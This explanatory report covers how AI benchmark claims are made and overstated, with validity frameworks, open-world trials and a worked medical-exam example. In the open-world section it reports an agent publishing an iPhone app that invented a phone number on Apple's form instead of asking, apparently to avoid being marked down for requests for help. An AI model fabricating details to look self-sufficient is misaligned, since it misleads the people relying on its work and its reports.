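This makes poor photographs an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors, because the groups may also differ in facial features or hairstyles that were rare in the programs' training data. The audit covers only the groups its makers labelled, so it can't show how well the programs work for people who don't fit the labels "male" and "female".

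Counterfactual analysis can get closer to a cause because it changes one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a version of BERT short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1 percent of the time. When they swapped the man and the woman, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2 percent of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0 percent of the time and the woman 60.5 percent. The texts were otherwise the same, so the model's answers depended on the gender of the names and on the job. This method is much harder to apply to images of faces, because it is difficult to change only one feature of a face.

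### Underclaiming

Methods that look for failures produce results that are easy to misuse. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted that hype is a real problem but argued that researchers trying to counter it often overcorrected, describing language systems as weaker than they were.

Test scores can be misleading when people select items because a system failed on them. If volunteers question a system and keep only the questions it gets wrong, it will score zero on the resulting test whether it normally fails on half of all questions or on one in a million. Similar systems will also tend to do badly, however capable they are. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people disagree about many questions of language, and a test maker could collect only those where that person disagreed with the majority.

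The same applies to the adversarial pairs on Raji and colleagues' list. Each pair is designed so that a system gets one item right and the other wrong, so its score is always 50 percent. Raji and colleagues recommend such pairs for finding a system's limits, and Bowman agrees that difficult items are useful for that. The objection is to treating the score as a measure of ability. Bowman's examples include another paper by Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the 2021 critique. That paper used results on items filtered in a similar way to argue that language models understand nothing.

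Another cause is citing results from old models as if they applied to new ones. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding misleading text to a passage could fool question-answering systems. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary questions but 39 on the harder of their two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 89 and 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

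Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on language model behaviour from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT, from 2018. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had only a few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa was about 96 percent accurate. A reader who compared DeBERTa's successes with papers on BERT's failures could easily conclude that the successes were fake.

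Old models are still common in research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available to the public at the time, using an index of overall capability from Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general and not about the models tested. (The index is itself a combination of benchmark scores, but Gringras and Salahshoor use it only to compare models.)

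Some gap is inevitable, because no paper can test a model better than the best one available. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers omit the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but their results did not confirm this. The use of outdated models may therefore be a problem in research generally more than one specific to critical papers.

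In medicine, the most rigorous studies test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints. They attribute this difference more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because it disappears among studies of model families that still receive updates. But a slow trial is more likely to finish after its model has been discontinued, so excluding discontinued models also excludes many of the slowest trials.

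Developers try to preserve what worked in the previous generation of models and fix what didn't, so an old model's failures are weaker evidence about a new model than an old model's successes. Bowman therefore suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

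Bowman thinks underclaiming also makes it harder to prevent harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warning that it treats some groups unfairly. People will also prepare badly for powerful systems if they underestimate today's.

### Open-world evaluation

One way to avoid underestimating a system is to give it a real job, with enough time, money and help to show what it can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and 17 colleagues published in May 2026, describes this approach and gives five dimensions for recognising it:

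- *Openness*: the system works with real users, services or platforms, and not in a simulation.
- *Complexity and duration*: the job has many connected steps and would take a person days or weeks.
- *Number of tasks*: there are few enough to examine each one closely.
- *Human intervention*: people may step in when something unrelated to the ability under test blocks the system.
- *Method of evaluation*: the evaluators mainly read the record of what the system did, and don't rely on a single score.

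An evaluation does not need all five. For example, Kapoor and colleagues count an experiment in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*, although the game is a closed environment.

They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low because a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, or a website's limit on requests can make a system fail a task. Cost also limits benchmarks, since a tester might spend $1,000 on one attempt at a difficult job, but few could afford to do that for hundreds of tasks.

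For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account.

Writing and submitting a breathing-exercise app took about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

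People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it. It recovered once someone reminded it.

The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. The record revealed this, but a pass or fail result would not have. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app had faults too, including a sound switch that did nothing.

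The trial shows that an agent could publish an app with very little help, which is useful for Apple to know before it receives thousands of such apps. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any success rate above about 5 percent. The trial also can't show which of two agents is better, because the same agent may do well one day and badly the next.

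Other researchers would struggle to repeat the trial exactly. Apple may change its forms or its reviewers may be stricter, and a later agent could find an account of this trial online. Reading the records takes expertise and time, and even a careful reader can overlook something in a log of millions of words. People also have to judge which interventions count against the agent.

They can also disagree about what a success means. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile Linux, a large and complicated operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that the compiler produced slow code and was far from what a professional would release. Both were accurate,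 but the enthusiasts were comparing the compiler with what earlier agents could do, and the critics were comparing it with what customers would expect.

Open-world evaluation therefore keeps the context that a benchmark score loses, but it is narrower. One app in one store is a tiny part of "deploying software". Kapoor and colleagues recommend using the method to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

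### A proof from outside any benchmark

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four kinds of computer check, including one with a separately written checking program, and none found an error.

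This is strong evidence of ability in ways no benchmark can match. Claude could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had solved the problem before. Mathematicians had wanted a solution for more than 160 years, so nobody chose the problem to suit a scoring program or the abilities of current models. The result also refutes any claim that AI systems can contribute nothing to the hardest open problems in mathematics, even if they have failed to solve many smaller ones.

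People talk about this open problem because Claude helped to solve it, just as a question enters an adversarial test because a system got it wrong. A problem selected this way shows what is possible, but not how often Claude can solve open problems. To measure that, someone would have to choose a list of them in advance and count the failures too.

The proof also came from a person and a model working together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting from a simpler case, and says that Claude supplied an essential idea near the end. The success therefore does not show what Claude would have done alone or with a less expert partner.

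The proof is mainly evidence of ability in similar work. A model that can help with it is very likely to be good at other difficult mathematics, especially where a computer can check each step. Most work, such as advising a patient or settling a dispute between neighbours, lacks such certain feedback, and the proof gives little information about how well Claude does there.

Even within mathematics, a correct proof is different from a clear explanation. Rubinstein began writing a guide to the argument with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

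## Standards for claims about coverage

People who report a proof or a benchmark score have to decide what to say about the system's other abilities, and they often claim more than the evidence supports. Researchers and government bodies have proposed several sets of rules to prevent this. Some rules help people build better tests, and others help them describe existing tests more accurately.

### An argument in four steps

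Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure that is standard in educational and psychological testing. It treats validity as a property of a conclusion, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A biology exam may be good evidence that someone knows biology and poor evidence that they would make a good nurse. In symbols,

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models, A for some assumptions and I for the inference. The scores support the inference only together with the assumptions, which people who overclaim tend to leave unstated. The procedure has four steps:

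1. *Define the inference.* State the intended conclusion, including which ability it is about, how widely it applies, and any smaller inferences it depends on.
2. *Specify its conditions.* List the assumptions that would make the conclusion follow from the scores.
3. *Gather evidence for and against the conditions.* This can include results for subgroups, other studies, and theory.
4. *Narrow the inference.* Cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again with the new version.

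The fourth step does the most to prevent overclaiming. Someone with little evidence for an assumption can't just mention this under "limitations" and keep the original headline.

The conditions don't have to hold perfectly. For example, test items should ideally play no part in building the models. If researchers have been adjusting their models to a test for years, its scores may still help predict performance on new items of the same kind, but the margin of error can be much wider, so the test needs more items.

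### Eight recommendations, tried out on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and derived eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. As an example, they applied the recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that require basic arithmetic.

| Recommendation | Fault it addresses | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | People understand words like "reasoning" differently | Clear definition, but it combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
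| Measure only that | Models fail for unrelated reasons, such as the answer format | The makers gave their own model a calculator, but didn't build one into the benchmark |
| Use representative items | Convenience samples leave gaps | Writers started from varied prompts and people checked the answers, but there are no reworded versions of questions |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Borrowed questions bring their faults with them | All the questions are new |
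| Prepare for contamination | Models may have seen the answers | No secret questions, and no marker text to help developers keep the test out of training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Lucky differences look real | The makers ran models several times and reported the spread |
| Analyse the errors | Nobody knows why models fail | The makers did no analysis, though others did later |
| Justify the test's validity | Nobody argues for the step from task to ability | The makers compared it with other mathematics tests, but didn't explain how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

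Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They have more doubts about it as a test of "logical reasoning". They also think contamination has probably raised scores over time, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions.

NIST, the American standards institute, gives almost the same example of a mismatch, in which a claim about "mathematical reasoning" is based on accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

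The assessment slightly overrates the sampling. Varied prompts produce varied questions, but each kind of school problem still has no known chance of selection, so no one could calculate a margin of error for school mathematics in general. For new benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of a domain. They also recommend statistical comparisons, which only 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed included.

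When an ability has no agreed definition, benchmark makers can at least say what they don't count as that ability. For example, they can say that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they suggest that makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item they skipped.

### Listing omissions and releasing the answers

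Yu and colleagues want each safety benchmark to list the kinds of risk it covers, the kinds it excludes, and its makers' assumptions about how people will use the system. For example, if a test of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leaves out manipulation over several messages, its makers should say so. A list of exclusions is more useful than the usual disclaimer that no test can guarantee safety, because that disclaimer is true of every test and gives readers no information about a particular one. However, the list can include only the omissions that the makers have thought of.

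They also recommend reporting test results as an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". If a model gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of test prompts, calling that figure the "probability" of unsafe behaviour invites people to apply it to ordinary use, where the prompts may be very different.

Even the most careful summary hides other faults. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the model's answer, its score and the test conditions. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

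With such data, anyone can check whether a question separates strong models from weak ones by calculating the correlation between success on that question and the score on all the others. On MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, this correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for two others, which some otherwise strong models got wrong more often than weaker models did. Such a low correlation can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key.

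Results from the archive also gave reason to doubt part of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. In one puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 puzzles by which models solved them, and puzzles in the same group mostly had the same answer. One group contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only "wolf" puzzles. Models' scores may therefore depend partly on which animals they tend to name, which a test of deduction should not measure.

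*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) covers more of a benchmark's life, from design to maintenance. Its 46 criteria come from published research and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and users. Many address practical faults, such as missing code or no way to report errors. The 14 design criteria include defining the ability being tested, explaining how the task represents it, and saying how the score should and shouldn't be interpreted. They also include reporting the scores that random guessing and humans would get.

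### A "comprehensive" medical test, rewritten

To see how these standards work together, suppose a company sells a suite of 2,000 exam questions, 500 each in cardiology, dermatology, paediatrics and psychiatry. It advertises the suite as "a comprehensive test of medical ability" and announces that a model scored 87 percent.

The advertisement invites the conclusion that the model is good at medicine. Nobody has a list of everything that includes, so the company needs a domain it can actually sample. Suppose it took its questions from four banks of past specialist exams, each with 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Those 40,000 questions are a clear domain. The company can then list what the suite covers and what it leaves out:

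| | In the suite | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialties | Cardiology, dermatology, paediatrics, psychiatry | All others, such as surgery, obstetrics and general practice |
| Work | Choosing the best of five answers about a written case | Questioning and examining a patient, ordering tests, explaining a diagnosis, following up |
| Material | Text | Scans, heart tracings, photographs of skin |
| Place | Exams in English from one country | Other languages, and countries with different diseases or medicines |

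The suite would not be comprehensive even if medical ability meant nothing more than passing written exams. Suppose the country has 40 specialties and each counts equally. The suite covers four of them, and the model averages 87 percent on those, so its average over all 40 could be anywhere from 0.1 × 87 = 8.7 percent to 8.7 + 90 = 98.7 percent. A model that does well in four specialties probably does reasonably well in the others, but the company would have to give evidence for that.

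A computer picked 500 questions at random from each bank, so every question had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. Questions picked because they were easy to license would not have justified a margin of error.

The model's results were:

| Specialty | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 460 | 92.0% | ±2.4 points |
| Paediatrics | 445 | 89.0% | ±2.7 points |
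| Dermatology | 430 | 86.0% | ±3.0 points |
| Psychiatry | 405 | 81.0% | ±3.4 points |
| **All four** | **1,740 of 2,000** | **87.0%** | **±1.5 points** |

The margin for all four comes from adding the uncertainty in each specialty:

1.96 × √((0.0736 + 0.0979 + 0.1204 + 0.1539) / (16 × 500)) ≈ 0.015

Each number in the inner brackets is a specialty's accuracy multiplied by its error rate. The 16 comes from squaring each specialty's weight of one quarter.

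A score needs this margin only if it is about more than the test itself. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and if the model always gives the same answers, 87.0 percent is exact. The ±1.5 points apply to generalized accuracy on the 40,000 questions in the banks, and neither kind of accuracy extends to surgery. As NIST points out in its summary of the report, two models can differ clearly on the test while the difference in the wider population remains uncertain.

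The company's claim also depends on conditions that the margin doesn't cover, so it runs three checks.

The first check is for memorised answers, since past exam questions often end up online. The exam board lets the company use 200 unpublished questions, 50 from each specialty, and the model gets 166 right, or 83 percent. This score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 4-point drop could be chance, but the true drop could also be as large as 9 points.

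Next, the company removes the five options from 200 of the original questions, chosen at random, and asks doctors to mark the model's written answers. They accept 148, or 74 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The drop is too large to be chance, so the company can't shorten "multiple-choice questions" to "medical questions" in its claim.

Finally, doctors read all 260 wrong answers and judge that 40 of them, or 2 percent of all answers, could seriously harm a patient. The score doesn't show this rate, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

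The company can now replace its advertisement with a claim that the evidence supports:

> The model correctly answered 87 percent of 2,000 multiple-choice questions (95 percent interval 85.5 to 88.5), drawn at random from one country's past specialist exams in cardiology, dermatology, paediatrics and psychiatry. Accuracy ranged from 81 percent in psychiatry to 92 percent in cardiology. Guessing would score 20 percent. The model scored 83 percent on 200 unpublished questions and 74 percent on 200 questions without answer options. Doctors judged that 40 of its 260 mistakes on the multiple-choice questions could seriously harm a patient. The suite does not test other specialties, images, conversations with patients or decisions about their care.

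This is too long for a headline, which is all many people will read. "Answers 87 percent of multiple-choice exam questions in four medical specialties" is short and still accurate. A limit is harder to leave out when it is part of the main statement. Microsoft put its caveat about DeBERTa in a separate sentence, and HotHardware omitted it.

Even with the narrower claim, a hospital could use the suite to decide which of two models to try first. But to claim that a model improves patient care, the company would need to study that care rather than add more exam questions.

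### Official guidance from 2026

NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. NIST says in the draft that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation.

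Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it directly measures what interests them or is only a proxy for it. It also advises them to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalizing beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The draft's wording on item-level data is mild, advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

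In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to "specify the scope of what is being covered and acknowledge any excluded aspects". Several of its points match Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. It also recommends reading the test items where possible, and warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score automatically. SuperGLUE's makers accepted this restriction when they chose their tasks.

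The Network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, which is where most overclaiming happens. An evaluator could follow it exactly and still give a good test a misleading headline, although the definition it requires would make the mistake easier to spot.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's next draft, from August, as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". An organisation first decides what it wants to know, then chooses test events and tools that produce data about it. This is close to Raji and colleagues' view that an evaluation should be tied to a particular context.

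The NeurIPS track that published Raji et al.'s critique is now called "Evaluations & Datasets" and treats evaluation itself as a subject of study (NeurIPS, 2026). Its call for papers invites audits of existing benchmarks and better ways to document claims. New datasets must come with machine-readable information about their creation and limitations (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers who want to publish there can't ignore this requirement as easily as they can ignore voluntary advice.

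### Whether people follow the standards

The evidence on current practice is mostly discouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked them against a list of details that readers need. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

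Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

The team gathered this information automatically from existing databases, so some of the missing details may appear in the original papers. The figures also measure how fully evaluations are documented more than how broad their claims are. A company could publish every setting of its medical test and still call the test comprehensive.

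Smaller studies found similar gaps. *BetterBench* scored 24 benchmarks in 2024 and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on older kinds of benchmark. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. Agent benchmarks have more to describe, such as the software environment, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean their makers were less careful.

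None of these studies compares claims from before and after people adopted a standard, so they provide no evidence that the standards make claims more accurate. The closest is Ribeiro and colleagues' small experiment with CheckList, but it tested how well a list helps people find faults in a model, not how honestly they would promote it.

### Costs and objections

People can complete a checklist without changing what they claim. The medical company could admit in an appendix that it left out 36 specialties and keep "comprehensive" on the front page. Corporate Compliance Insights, discussing NIST's August draft, similarly warns compliance staff against aiming to show that a system has "passed". They should ask whether the evaluation was designed to tell them what they needed to know.

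An average checklist score can hide the omissions that matter most for a coverage claim. *BetterBench* gives each criterion 0, 5, 10 or 15 points and considers an average of 10 reasonably good. A benchmark with full marks on 11 of the 14 design criteria and zero on the other three would average 11.8. It would pass even if those three were defining the ability, explaining how the task represents it, and saying how to interpret the score. A reviewer should therefore check these three separately and compare the answers with the title and abstract.

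The work also takes time. Reuel, Chim and colleagues note that new forms often duplicate what evaluators have already written elsewhere, and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past, so they fill in their cards automatically where they can. Evaluators who publish item-level results have to convert and check the files, but they don't have to rerun their tests because they already have the answers.

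Publishing questions can also help future models memorise them. OpenEval replies that developers can use a public list to remove test questions from their training data, and that evaluators can delay publication or restrict access. But removal works only if developers cooperate, and delay stops outsiders from checking a result when it first attracts attention. Publishing a random sample of the questions immediately and keeping the rest secret for later tests seems a sensible compromise.

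Buyers and regulators may find narrow claims less useful. A hospital manager can't tell whether a model is good enough from a statement about exam questions in four specialties. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance, certification and legal compliance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training.

A claim broader than the evidence supports only seems more useful. Buyers usually need a claim about their own work, which is a different domain from the one tested. Diddee and colleagues point out that "coding ability" may mean Python syntax to one person and running several processes at once in Go to another, so no fixed description of a benchmark can suit both. With item-level results, each could look up the questions relevant to them.

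Some decisions need an overall judgement. The hospital has to decide whether to buy the model, and a developer has to decide whether to release a system. Narrow claims still allow that judgement, but they let the hospital decide how much weight to give each result. It might care far more about the 40 dangerous mistakes than about the difference between 81 and 92 percent.

The judgement also depends on how people will use the system. The Princeton researchers argue that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone. They also want evaluators to run each task several times, because two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. A hospital could learn to keep certain tasks away from a system that always fails on them, but it would have to check all the work of one that fails unpredictably.
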